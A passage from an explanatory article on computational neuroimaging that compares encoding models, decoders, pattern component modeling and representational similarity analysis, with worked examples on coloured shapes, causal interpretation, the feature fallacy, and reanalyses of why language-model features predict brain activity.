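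The 2009 study used this approach to reconstruct photographs. It combined the wavelet and category models with a prior based on natural images, and the reconstructions resembled the originals in structure and subject. Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that the details in such a picture may come from the prior instead of the brain, so a more realistic reconstruction isn't necessarily better evidence about the code.

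Going from a decoder to an encoding model is much harder because we would need to know all the features that could evoke a particular activity pattern, and noise makes them impractical to measure. The coloured shapes illustrate a more basic obstacle, which is that perfect decoders for colour and shape are compatible with both codes, so we can't use them to determine whether the third channel exists.

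Naselaris and colleagues therefore recommend fitting encoding models first, testing them on held-out data, and then deriving decoders from them. They still want the decoders, partly because decoders pool the signals of many voxels and partly because researchers can compare a decoder's estimate of a stimulus directly with a person's own judgements. To compare an encoding model's predicted voxel responses with those judgements, researchers also need a model that links the responses to behaviour.

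### Do encoding models follow cause and effect?

In a perception experiment, the image causes the brain activity. An encoding model also goes from image to response, so it could be a model of what the brain computes, at least at some level of abstraction. A decoder that goes from response to image runs against the causal direction. Kriegeskorte and Douglas count this as a reason to use encoding models to test theories of perception. But they point out that when the variable is a person's behaviour, such as a button press, the brain activity is the cause, so the decoder follows the causal direction.

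*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) works out which causal conclusions these models support. If a channel's activity depends on the stimulus, then either the stimulus affects the activity, the activity affects the stimulus, or something else affects both. Choosing the stimuli at random rules out the last two possibilities. When researchers interpret one model at a time, this is the only case that gives an unambiguous causal conclusion. Even then, the encoding model can't distinguish an area that the stimulus affects directly from one that it affects only through another area.

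In a follow-up, *The right tool for the right question*, Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017) gave numerical examples of this. They invented two small systems in which they knew every causal effect, then calculated the weights that regression would find with unlimited data. In the first system, the brightness of an image affects four brain areas, called V, D, C and T. An effect of −2 means that activity falls by two units when brightness rises by one.

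| | V | D | C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of brightness | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Encoding weight | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Decoder weight, all areas | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder weight, V left out | – | −1/7 | −1/7 | 1/7 |

The encoding weights are exactly right. The decoder that uses all four areas gives weight only to V, because brightness reaches the other areas through V and they add no information about brightness once V's activity is known. If the researchers hadn't recorded V, the decoder would give C a negative weight, even though brightness increases C's activity.

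The encoding result depends on brightness being a single variable that the experimenter sets. In a study with natural photographs, researchers can randomise which photograph appears and conclude that the photograph caused the response. But each photograph's features all appear together. The weight for one wavelet or category doesn't have the same causal meaning, because it can change when the researchers add a correlated feature to the model.

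The second system concerns behaviour. Activity in areas T, C, M and D comes before a movement, and the question is how each area affects the person's performance.

| | T | C | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on performance | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding weight | −1/5 | −4/5 | 4/5 | −12/5 |
| Decoder weight, all areas | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoder weight, M left out | 1/5 | 1/5 | – | −2/5 |

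This time the encoding weights are badly misleading. D has no effect on performance but gets by far the largest weight, and T gets a negative weight even though it improves performance. The decoder with all four areas is no better a guide to total effects, because T and C affect performance only through M and so get weights of zero.

A simpler case shows how an area like D can get such a large weight. Suppose that area X affects performance with a weight of 1 and drives area Y with a weight of 3, while Y has no effect on performance. If X's activity has a variance of 1, and other influences add a variance of 1 to performance, an encoding model that predicts each area from performance has a weight of 1/2 for X and 3/2 for Y. Experimenters can't solve this problem by randomisation, because they can randomise the images that people see but not how well people perform.

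Researchers can learn more by fitting both models to the same data. Weichwald and colleagues show that if a stimulus affects an area, but the area adds nothing to a decoder that already uses all the others, then the effect must be indirect. They applied this rule to electrical scalp recordings from 18 men who followed on-screen instructions to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that the instruction directly affected 8–14 Hz rhythms over sensorimotor cortex, visual cortex or both, and that it affected rhythms in two higher areas, the precuneus and anterior cingulate cortex, only through activity elsewhere in the cortex. "Directly" here means only that the effect didn't pass through other signals in the analysis, so it could still have passed through an area that the researchers didn't record.

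## How are encoding models, pattern component models and similarity analysis related?

In the previous section, decoders for colour and shape scored the same on two invented codes, while an encoding model scored differently on each. Two other methods would also have distinguished the codes. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between activity patterns in a brain region with the distances a hypothesis predicts. Pattern component modeling (PCM) compares hypotheses by the probability of the observed activity profiles under each one, without fitting weights to individual channels. PCM originated in *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations* (Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues, 2011).

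Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) showed in *Representational models* that the three methods, in their usual forms, all test hypotheses about the same table of numbers, called the second-moment matrix. The methods still look quite different in use.

### The second-moment matrix

As before, *U* is the table of noise-free responses, with a row for each condition and a column for each channel. If there are *P* channels, the second-moment matrix is

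*G* = *UU*ᵀ / *P*

Each entry of *G* belongs to a pair of conditions and is the product of their responses in each channel, averaged across channels. The entry is large and positive if the channels that respond strongly to one condition also respond strongly to the other.

Code 1 from the previous section had two channels. One responded with *a*, which is 1 for red and −1 for green, and the other with *b*, which is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Its second-moment matrix is:

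| | Red circle | Red square | Green circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Red square | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Green circle | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green square | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Code 2 had a third channel, whose response was 2*ab*. This channel gave the same response to red circles and green squares, which changes the entry for that pair from −1 to 2/3.

Swapping the columns of *U* leaves *G* unchanged, so researchers can't tell from *G* which channel did what. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte accept this loss because a downstream neuron can use a signal regardless of which neurons carry it. The size of *G* depends only on the number of conditions, so researchers can also compare two people, or a person and an artificial network, without matching up their channels.

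Some researchers subtract each pattern's mean across channels before computing *G*, which makes *G* a covariance matrix. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte keep the mean because a region might signal stimulus intensity, for example, by raising all its responses together.

### What *G* says about decoding

*G* is worth testing because it determines how well a linear decoder can recover any feature of the conditions. Let *f* hold the feature's value for each condition, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) for colour. A linear decoder has a vector *v* of weights, one per channel, and its outputs for the conditions are *Uv*. *f*ᵀ*Uv* measures how closely those outputs follow the feature, so a good decoder has a large (*f*ᵀ*Uv*)² relative to the noise.

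Suppose that the noise is Gaussian and isotropic, which means that it has the same variance in every channel and is independent between channels. The amount of noise in the output then depends only on the overall length of *v*, not on which channels have the large weights. We can therefore fix the length at 1 and look for the direction that gives the most signal. The best direction is that of *U*ᵀ*f*, and the signal is then

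(*f*ᵀ*Uv*)² = ‖*U*ᵀ*f*‖² = *f*ᵀ*UU*ᵀ*f* = *P* × *f*ᵀ*Gf*

The responses appear in the result only through *G*. For the two codes, with a noise variance of 1, the formula gives:

| Feature | Signal, code 1 | Signal, code 2 | Best linear accuracy, code 1 | Best linear accuracy, code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, *a* | 16 | 16 | 84% | 84% |
| Shape, *b* | 16 | 16 | 84% | 84% |
| Combination, *ab* | 0 | 64 | 50% | 98% |

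The accuracies for colour and shape match those in the previous section. The last row shows the difference that decoders for colour and shape miss, and *G* is enough to calculate it without training another decoder.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte extend the argument to nonlinear decoders. To recover a feature, a decoder has to distinguish every pair of conditions that differ in that feature. *G* determines how distinguishable each pair is. Once the conditions are distinguished, a lookup table can assign any value to each one.

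Real noise is rarely isotropic. Neighbouring voxels share noise, so researchers usually estimate the noise covariance Σ and multiply the responses by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the noise roughly equal and independent across channels. In single neurons, the noise tends to grow with the firing rate, and taking the square root of the rates reduces this dependence. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, caution that it isn't clear whether a suitable transformation always exists when the noise has a more complicated structure.

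### From inner products to distances

RSA starts from the distance between each pair of activity patterns. If *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the patterns for two conditions, expanding the square gives their squared distance per channel:

*d*ᵢⱼ = ‖*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ‖² / *P* = *G*ᵢᵢ − 2*G*ᵢⱼ + *G*ⱼⱼ

For a red circle and a green square in code 1, this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The full set of distances is:

| Pair of shapes | Code 1 | Code 2 |
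|---|---|---|
| Same colour, different shape | 2 | 20/3 |
| Different colour, same shape | 2 | 20/3 |
| Different colour and shape | 4 | 8/3 |

Of the three other stimuli, the green square, which shares neither of the red circle's properties, is the furthest from it in code 1 but the closest in code 2. A researcher who expected code 1 would see from the distances that something was wrong, even without having thought of a channel for *ab*.

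The conversion also works in reverse, with one exception. If every stimulus raised the response of channel 1 by an extra 5 units, the distances would stay the same but *G* would change, because distances don't depend on how far the patterns are from zero. Subtracting the average pattern from every pattern removes this ambiguity. With *D* as the table of squared distances and *K* as the number of conditions, the centred matrix is

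*G* = −½ *HDH*

where *H* is the identity matrix with 1/*K* subtracted from every entry. Once the patterns are centred, *G* and *D* contain the same information. Estimating distances from noisy recordings raises further problems, which a later section covers.

### What an encoding model predicts about *G*

For encoding models, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte call the table of features *M* (it was *F* in the first section) and put the weights for all channels into one table, *W*, so that *U* = *MW*. Substituting this into the definition of *G* gives

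*G* = *MWW*ᵀ*M*ᵀ / *P* = *M*Ω*M*ᵀ

where Ω is the second-moment matrix of the weights. Its diagonal shows how large each feature's weights are across channels. The other entries show whether channels with a large weight for one feature tend to have a large weight for another.

The features alone therefore don't predict *G*. The model also needs Ω, and this comes from the weight prior, an assumption about how large the weights are likely to be. If the prior is Gaussian, centred on zero and has covariance *s*Ω, the weights that give the smallest expected error on new data are

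*Ŵ* = (*M*ᵀ*M* + (σ²/*s*) Ω⁻¹)⁻¹ *M*ᵀ*Û*

where *Û* holds the training responses, σ² is the variance of their noise, and *s* sets the overall strength of the signal. When Ω is the identity matrix, this is the ridge regression formula from the first section, with λ = σ²/*s*. The right penalty is thus the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights, and the model predicts that *G* is proportional to *MM*ᵀ.

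### The weight prior as part of the hypothesis

In ridge regression, the penalty is part of the hypothesis, along with the features, and not just a way to stabilise the fit. A comparison with ordinary least squares shows why.

Each channel's activity profile can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per condition. With two features, every profile the model can produce lies on a plane in that space. Ordinary least squares finds the point on the plane closest to the training data and uses it as the prediction. The features therefore affect the prediction only through the plane they define (or, with more features, the subspace).

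Suppose one researcher thinks that a region represents colour and shape equally strongly, while another thinks that it represents colour ten times as strongly. The first uses the features *a* and *b*, and the second uses 10*a* and *b*. Both pairs define the same plane. Ordinary least squares assigns 10*a* one tenth of the weight it assigns *a*, so the two models make exactly the same predictions and no amount of data could distinguish them. With a ridge penalty, the predicted matrices are *aa*ᵀ + *bb*ᵀ and 100*aa*ᵀ + *bb*ᵀ, so data can distinguish the two hypotheses.

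The problem is worst in a saturated model, which has as many independent features as there are conditions. Its features span the whole space, so ordinary least squares can fit any training data perfectly, including the noise. When the test data are new measurements of the same conditions, every saturated model predicts the training responses, so they all get the same score.

Saturated models can make different predictions if they have different priors on their weights. With the four coloured shapes, *a*, *b*, *ab* and a constant form a saturated set. Suppose a colour-and-shape model gives the weights for *a* and *b* a prior variance of 1 and the other weights 1/16, while a second model gives the weights for *ab* a variance of 1 and the rest 1/16. The noise variance is 1, and the training responses of code 2's third channel equal their true values, 2*ab*. Without the priors, both models would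 predict 2*ab*. With them, the colour-and-shape model predicts only 0.4*ab*, because it attributes most of the apparent effect to noise, and the second model predicts 1.6*ab*, which is much closer to the true value.

The exact prediction is more accurate than both shrunken ones only because the training responses in this example have no noise. In real data, shrinking by roughly the right amount improves predictions, and a model with an accurate prior shrinks in the right directions.

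Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte conclude that choosing a form of regularisation means choosing a hypothesis about the brain. Fitting a model without regularisation amounts to assuming that all weights are equally plausible, however large. This prior has an infinite second moment, so the model doesn't predict any particular *G*.

In ridge regression, rescaling a feature therefore changes the hypothesis, as the example of 10*a* shows, and so does changing the number of features that describe a property. Ten identical copies of the colour feature contribute 10*aa*ᵀ to *MM*ᵀ, the same as one copy whose weights have ten times the variance. So a feature space with hundreds of descriptors of edges and only a few of colour may contain a strong, unintended assumption about their relative importance.

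### Comparing hypotheses without fitting weights

If hypotheses differ only in the *G* they predict, a researcher may not need the weights of individual channels. The documentation for the PCM software toolbox suggests that choosing specific features and fitting weights for each voxel may be "unnecessary distractions".

PCM treats each channel's true activity profile as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and second-moment matrix *sG*. If *y* holds all the measurements from one channel, the model predicts that they also follow a Gaussian distribution, with covariance

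*V* = *s* *ZGZ*ᵀ + σ²*I*

where *Z* records which condition each measurement came from. The first term is the variance that the hypothesis predicts, and the second is noise. Adding up the log-likelihoods of all channels gives

log *p*(*Y* | *G*) = −(*P*/2) log|*V*| − ½ Σⱼ *y*ⱼᵀ*V*⁻¹*y*ⱼ + constant

The sum is large when the measured profiles vary in directions where the hypothesis predicts little variance, and this lowers the likelihood. The term with log|*V*| also lowers it if the hypothesis allows for a lot of variance, so a model can't win just by making almost any profile plausible. (When the data contain nuisance effects, such as slow drifts in the scanner signal, PCM uses a version of the likelihood that removes them first.)

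Here is a small example with one measurement per condition and with *s* and σ² both equal to 1. Model 1 says that a region represents colour and shape, so *G* = *aa*ᵀ + *bb*ᵀ. Model 2 says that it represents colour and the combination, so *G* = *aa*ᵀ + (*ab*)(*ab*)ᵀ. The likelihoods of code 2's three activity profiles compare as follows:

| Channel | Profile | Which model makes it more likely? |
|---|---|---|
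| 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | Neither |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | Model 1, by a factor of 5 |
| 3 | 2, −2, −2, 2 | Model 2, by a factor of 600 |

The factors multiply across channels, so together the three profiles favour model 2 by about 120 to 1. The calculation does not fit the weights, because the likelihood averages over every value they could take. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, in their later review, describe the cross-validated score of an encoding model as an approximation to this average.

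In practice, PCM fits *s* and σ² because signal and noise levels differ between people and brain regions. But a hypothesis that fixes *G* has only these two free parameters, however many features went into it. Researchers can therefore compare such models directly, without correcting for the number of features or using the held-out data that encoding models need.

Researchers often don't know how strongly a region represents each feature. They can then use PCM to model *G* as a weighted sum of components, such as ω₁*aa*ᵀ + ω₂*bb*ᵀ, and fit the strengths ω₁ and ω₂. A model with these extra parameters can overfit, so it needs separate test data or some other correction. Diedrichsen, Yokoi and Arbuckle, in *Pattern component modeling*, stress that PCM, like an encoding model, can test how well a hypothesis predicts new activity patterns.

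*Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses* (2025) describes a related method, GSN, that estimates the distributions of signal and noise. In simulations with a known answer, it recovered the signal distribution better than simpler approaches and improved estimates of how many dimensions the signal has. GSN doesn't improve estimates of the response to any single event. PCM likewise describes a population of channels without estimating each one's true profile.

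### The feature fallacy

Even if a model with features for colour and shape beats all its rivals, the comparison can't show that the region represents colour and shape rather than some other pair of variables, because other features predict exactly the same *G*.

For the four stimuli in the order red circle, red square, green circle, green square, the features for colour and shape are

*a* = (1, 1, −1, −1)

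*b* = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Now take two different features:

*c* = (√2, 0, 0, −√2)

*d* = (0, √2, −√2, 0)

Feature *c* contrasts red circles with green squares and ignores the other two stimuli, while *d* contrasts red squares with green circles. As a description of what neurons do, this is a very different hypothesis. But with equal and independent weights, both pairs predict the same second-moment matrix:

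| | Red circle | Red square | Green circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Red square | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Green circle | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Green square | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This is because *c* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *d* = (*a* − *b*)/√2, so the new pair is the old one rotated by 45 degrees (and reflected). Any other angle would also work, so infinitely many pairs predict this matrix. They all have the same likelihood under PCM and the same distances under RSA.

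Ridge regression can't distinguish the original pair from the rotated pair either, even when fitted to one channel at a time. Predicting a channel that responds with *a* takes weights of 1 and 0 on the original pair, or 0.71 and 0.71 on the rotated pair. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so the penalty and the predictions are the same.

This can also happen when the features are correlated. For example, the features *a* + ½*b* and *a* − ½*b* are positively correlated, and both mix colour with shape. They predict 2*aa*ᵀ + ½*bb*ᵀ, the same as the prediction of a model with separate colour and shape features in which colour is stronger.

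The feature fallacy is attributing a model's success to the particular features used to express it. The term appears in the title of a 2019 book chapter by Diedrichsen, which is in the PCM toolbox's reference list. The risk is greatest when researchers map fitted weights onto the brain. In the example, a map of the weights for *a* and *b* would show a channel devoted purely to colour. A map of the weights for *c* and *d* would account for the data just as well, but it would show the same channel responding equally to two features.

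Such maps are common. *From Contrasts to Representations*, a review of fMRI methods, says that the weights of a voxelwise encoding model can be interpreted to find each voxel's functional tuning, and illustrates this with a map coloured by selectivity for different concepts. I think this is reasonable if "tuning" means the responses that the model predicts, because rotating the features doesn't change those, but not if it means that the brain uses the researcher's axes.

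New stimuli can sometimes distinguish between feature sets that fit equally well. A grey circle has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so (*a* + *b*)/√2 is 0.71. If a researcher instead defined *c* as a detector that responds only to red circles and green squares, *c* would be 0 for the grey circle, and an experiment could test this. New stimuli can't prevent the fallacy when one set of features is a rotation of the other for every possible stimulus.

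### How often each method picks the right model

If the three methods test the same thing, they should usually agree, but one may need less data than another. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte checked this with simulated fMRI data from three experimental designs, each with eight scanning runs and 160 voxels.

In one design, people move each of their five fingers. One model predicts *G* from the muscle activity that the movements need, and a rival model predicts it from how the fingers tend to move together in everyday life. Neither model requires specifying features, because the correlations between movements (or between muscle patterns) predict *G* directly. A second design applies the same two models to 31 combinations of fingers moved at the same time. In the third, people look at 96 images, and each of seven models comes from one layer of a seven-layer image-recognition network.

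For each design and model, the researchers generated 3,000 data sets in which that model was true. They then counted how often each method preferred the true model to a rival, so guessing would be right half the time. PCM was the most accurate in all three designs. Its lead, in percentage points, was:

| PCM's lead over | Five fingers | 31 chords | 96 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-based RSA | 1.48 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
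| Encoding model with a weight prior | 1.98 | 1.17 | 0.85 |

Likelihood-based RSA takes into account that larger estimated distances are noisier and that distances with a condition in common have related errors. PCM's lead was statistically significant in four of the six comparisons, and RSA and the encoding models did not differ significantly.

These simulations favoured PCM because the signal and noise were Gaussian and the voxels were independent, as PCM assumes. Under those conditions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test is more powerful. The other two methods were only slightly less powerful, which is more informative than PCM's lead. The simulations don't show whether PCM would keep that lead in recordings that violate its assumptions.

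The weight prior mattered much more than the choice of method. Without it, the researchers had to reduce each model to a few principal components, the directions that account for most of its predicted variance. Accuracy peaked at two components for the fingers, three for the chords and five for the images, then fell as they added more, reaching chance when the models became saturated. With the prior, adding components only improved accuracy.

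The simulations also suggest caution in using explained variance (*R*²) to choose between models. On held-out data, *R*² was negative for every model without a prior, because the predictions were too extreme. For the chords and the images, *R*² picked the right model less often than correlation did, even with a prior. *R*² penalises predictions of the wrong size, and their size depends heavily on λ, which the researchers had to estimate separately for each model and each split of the data. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the predictions, so errors in λ affected it less.

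Because the accuracies are so close, the choice between methods depends mostly on what else a researcher wants to know. An encoding model describes each voxel separately, so it is the natural choice for studying where in the cortex different responses occur. RSA gives a distance for every pair of conditions, so a researcher can easily check whether a region distinguishes two particular stimuli. To answer the same question with PCM, a researcher would have to fit one model in which the two patterns differ and another in which they don't, then compare their likelihoods.

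Computing time can also matter. With 96 images there are 4,560 distances, so likelihood-based RSA has to invert a matrix with 4,560 rows. The corresponding PCM matrix has 768 rows, one for each image in each run. For the encoding models, finding λ took most of the computing time.

### What *G* leaves out

RSA, PCM, linear decoders and ridge regression all give the same overall results when the response channels are rotated. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an intruder alters an electrophysiologist's table of V1 responses, *U*, by multiplying it by a rotation matrix *R*. Each new channel is a mixture of the old ones. V1 neurons normally respond to a small part of the visual field, but every channel now responds a little to stimuli everywhere, so the electrophysiologist no longer recognises the data. The overall results of the four analyses stay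 the same because (*UR*)(*UR*)ᵀ = *UU*ᵀ.

*G* therefore doesn't determine how individual channels are tuned. It can't show whether a few neurons carry a piece of information or thousands each carry a little of it. This makes no difference to a downstream neuron with access to the whole population, which can undo the rotation by changing its weights. But a real neuron receives input from only some of the neurons in an area like V1.

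The coloured shapes show what can happen. Code 1 has channels that respond with *a* and *b*. Rotating it gives a code whose channels respond with *c* and *d*, and which has the same *G*. If the noise variance is 1 in every channel, the best decoding accuracies are:

| Code | Channels available | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Both | 84% | 84% |
| Rotated | Both | 84% | 84% |
| Original | Channel 1 only | 84% | 50% |
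| Rotated | Channel 1 only | 71% | 71% |

A neuron connected only to channel 1 could decode colour from the original code as well as a neuron connected to every channel, but it could not decode shape. In the rotated code, it would receive a mediocre signal about both.

Kriegeskorte and Wei give several other reasons why the brain might favour one set of tuning curves over another with the same *G*. Firing rates can't fall below zero or rise above some maximum, and a rotated code may not fit within those limits. Spikes use energy, so a code that needs fewer of them uses less. Some tuning curves may also be easier for the brain to compute or learn. Recurrent networks trained to keep track of an animal's head direction, for example, develop units with bell-shaped tuning.

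*G* also cannot show whether the rest of the brain uses the information. Pohl and colleagues (2026) distinguish several claims that researchers make when they say a neural response represents a feature. The response may be sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, or functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. A positive *f*ᵀ*Gf* is evidence only of sensitivity.

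*G* omits some information that the recordings contain. It completely describes the distribution of activity profiles if that distribution is Gaussian and centred on zero, but the real distribution may not be. In V1, for instance, a neuron often responds to a stimulus in either of two places but seldom to stimuli in both. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte point to work by Norman-Haignere and colleagues, who replaced the Gaussian weight prior with a Gamma distribution, which allows only positive weights and can make most of them small.

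With a non-Gaussian prior, the data can sometimes favour one set of features over a rotated set. Suppose a hypothesis allows each channel a nonzero weight for only one feature. Channels that respond with *a* and *b* then fit the features for colour and shape perfectly. They don't fit *c* and *d*, because each channel would need nonzero weights for both. The data can distinguish the two pairs only because the hypothesis includes a claim about individual channels that *G* doesn't contain.

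## Can an encoding model succeed with the wrong features?

An encoding model can predict responses well above chance with the wrong features when those features vary systematically with the ones the responses depend on. This problem differs from the feature fallacy in the previous section, which involved feature sets that make identical predictions.

How often a word appears near verbs such as "eat" or "push" is related to its meaning, so these counts could predict brain responses that depend only on meaning, even if the brain doesn't keep track of the counts. Spelling features couldn't predict those responses, because a word's spelling has almost no relation to its meaning.

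### Predicting binary digits from decimal digits

Popov, Ostarek and Tenison demonstrated the problem with a simulation in which they knew the code. Their stimuli were the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. The 17 binary digits of each number served as the responses of 17 voxels, and its five decimal digits were the features. The number 3,497, for example, had the features 0, 3, 4, 9 and 7, and the responses 00000110110101001.

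They fitted a linear regression for each binary digit on 90% of the numbers and predicted the digits of the other 10%. For each test number, they then ranked the true patterns of all the test numbers by their closeness to the predicted pattern. A percentile rank of 1 means the right pattern was the closest, and guessing would average 0.5. The mean rank was 0.70 (standard deviation 0.24), significantly above chance. Someone who inferred the format of the code from this success would conclude that the voxels represent decimal digits.

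The model succeeds because a weighted sum of either set of digits gives the number itself:

*N* = 10,000*d*₁ + 1,000*d*₂ + 100*d*₃ + 10*d*₄ + *d*₅ = 65,536*b*₁ + 32,768*b*₂ + … + *b*₁₇

The first binary digit, *b*₁, is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so it tends to be 1 when the first decimal digit is high. Across all the numbers, the best weighted sum of decimal digits explains about 68% of the variance in *b*₁. It explains less than 1% for *b*₂, which changes to 1 at 32,768, back to 0 at 65,536 and to 1 again at 98,304. It explains 3% for the last binary digit, because the final decimal digit averages 5 in odd numbers and 4 in even ones. A ranking that used only the true value of *b*₁, with ties broken at random, would average about 0.73. A score of 0.70 therefore requires little more than a rough estimate of the number's size.

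Popov and colleagues objected to a common inference in brain imaging, and one of their examples is a 2016 study by Fernandino and others. That study used ratings of words for colour, motion, sound, shape and action to predict the brain activity that the words evoked. The model's mean accuracy was 61%, and Fernandino and others suggested that the brain represents concepts as combinations of sensory and motor information. But the ratings correlate with word co-occurrence, so they could predict the activity even if the brain regions involved encoded which words tend to occur together. The result is still evidence against a code that is only arbitrarily related to the ratings.

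The simulation refutes the inference from above-chance prediction to format. It doesn't refute the inference from prediction at the noise ceiling. The simulated responses contain no noise, so the ceiling is an R² of 1 for every binary digit, and the decimal model is far below it. When the code merely relabelled the decimal digits, by contrast, identification was perfect. (As with the coloured shapes, this depends on the fitted step being linear.)

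### The single-model-significance fallacy

Kriegeskorte and Douglas call the more general mistake the single-model-significance fallacy, which is to treat one model's explaining significant variance as evidence for that model. They compare it to a significant linear correlation, which shows that two variables are related but not that the relation is a straight line. For instance, if *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its correlation with *x*² is 0.97.

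Their remedy is to test several models, measure how much of the explainable variance each one captures at a given level of generalization, and check whether the differences between models are statistically reliable. In the number simulation, an obvious alternative model whose only feature is the size of the number also explains 68% of the variance in *b*₁, so for that voxel the decimal digits contribute nothing beyond size. Researchers could find this problem by comparing the two models, even if they had not thought of binary.

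An encoding model should be tested against serious rivals. Popov and colleagues warn that a model of word meaning should be compared with another theory of meaning, not just with a model of what the printed word looks like. Even then, the winner is only the best of the models tested.

### Known networks in place of the brain

Nobody knows the right model of a real brain region, so researchers can directly check whether their comparisons pick the right model only on a system whose workings they know. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) did this in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by using artificial networks in place of the brain.

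They used six image-recognition networks. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S adds recurrent connections. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which combines distant parts of the image through attention, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 mixes information between patches by a different method. One network at a time served as the target. The researchers sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers and used ridge regression to predict their activations from the layers of every candidate. One candidate always had the target's architecture and training data but different random starting weights, except for MLP-Mixer, where the weights were identical too.

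These conditions were easier than any neuroscientist gets, because there was no noise and the right architecture was among the candidates. The right architecture had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S, which is recurrent, was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, so a researcher would have wrongly inferred that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

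Han and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is related to representational similarity analysis and fits no weights. The right architecture had the highest CKA score for the targets they tested, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high.

Neuroscientists usually want to know about a broad design principle, such as whether the visual system works more like a convolutional network or a transformer. To test this, the researchers compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers and excluded the target's exact architecture from the candidates. With regression, the two classes didn't differ significantly for ten layers across three targets. They did for the other layers, but scores varied so much within each class that someone testing only a few networks could easily have picked the wrong class.

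The same team compared networks with real recordings from macaque visual cortex. Outside V1, the scores of very different architectures had a standard deviation of less than 0.03. AlexNet predicted the recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, which leaves little room for a better model to score noticeably higher.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise, using human judgements instead of neural responses. People saw three pictures of objects and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear transformation of the features of each of 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million of these choices. Each fitted model then generated artificial choices that were as variable as people's. They refitted all 20 networks from scratch to each set of artificial choices, to see whether the network that had generated the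 set would predict held-out choices best.

This kind of check is called model recovery. Guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time. The check identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help. The mistakes were also systematic, as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 repeatedly came out as the best predictor of choices that other networks had generated.

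On the real human choices, several of the 20 networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. A near-ceiling score didn't identify the right network, because the fitted transformation was flexible enough for several networks to score that well. Avitan and Golan caution that the problem may be larger or smaller for neural data. In one respect, real experiments are worse than their simulation, because the true model is never among the candidates.

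### Why do language models predict brain activity?

Features from language models are among the best predictors of brain activity during reading and listening. In 2021, Schrimpf and others compared 43 models and found that those better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting neural responses. They took this as evidence that the brain also predicts words.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, proposed another explanation, which is that a network trained to predict words learns features that are useful for almost anything to do with language. They recorded fMRI from five people who listened to about five hours of stories, and fitted encoding models with 97 sets of features taken from language models, translation models, word embeddings and grammatical tagging tasks. Across the 97, they correlated encoding performance with three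 other measures:

| Measure of the features | Correlation with encoding performance |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Predicting the other sets of features ("generality") | 0.864 |
| Predicting features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

Antonello and Huth argue that correlations of this kind can't support a causal claim for either generality or word prediction. If the first correlation showed that the brain predicts words, the third would show that it translates English into German, but none of the participants spoke fluent German. The first two correlations don't differ significantly, so they can't settle whether generality or word prediction matters more.

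Antonello and Huth also compared layers within one language model, GPT-2 Small. Its twelfth and last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth was the best at predicting brain activity. Adding the twelfth layer to the ninth explained no significant extra variance anywhere in the cortex. This fits poorly with the idea that the brain represents specific next-word predictions, though fMRI may be too slow and coarse to detect them. Antonello and Huth argue only that encoding models haven't yet provided evidence for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input. They don't count any of their results as evidence against it.

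Schrimpf and others had also reported that GPT2-XL explained 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset, which sounds like the ceiling case that the number simulation does not undermine. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same three datasets and found a problem with the held-out data. They concentrated on two experiments in which people read short passages, with one scan per sentence. Scans of sentences from the same passage resemble each other, and earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both the training and the test set.

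To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content, which recorded only which passage a sentence belonged to and which other sentences were near it. With random splits, these features beat GPT2-XL and accounted for 81.5% and 62.7% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the pattern across GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers became the best. High scores on random splits are therefore weak evidence about the features.

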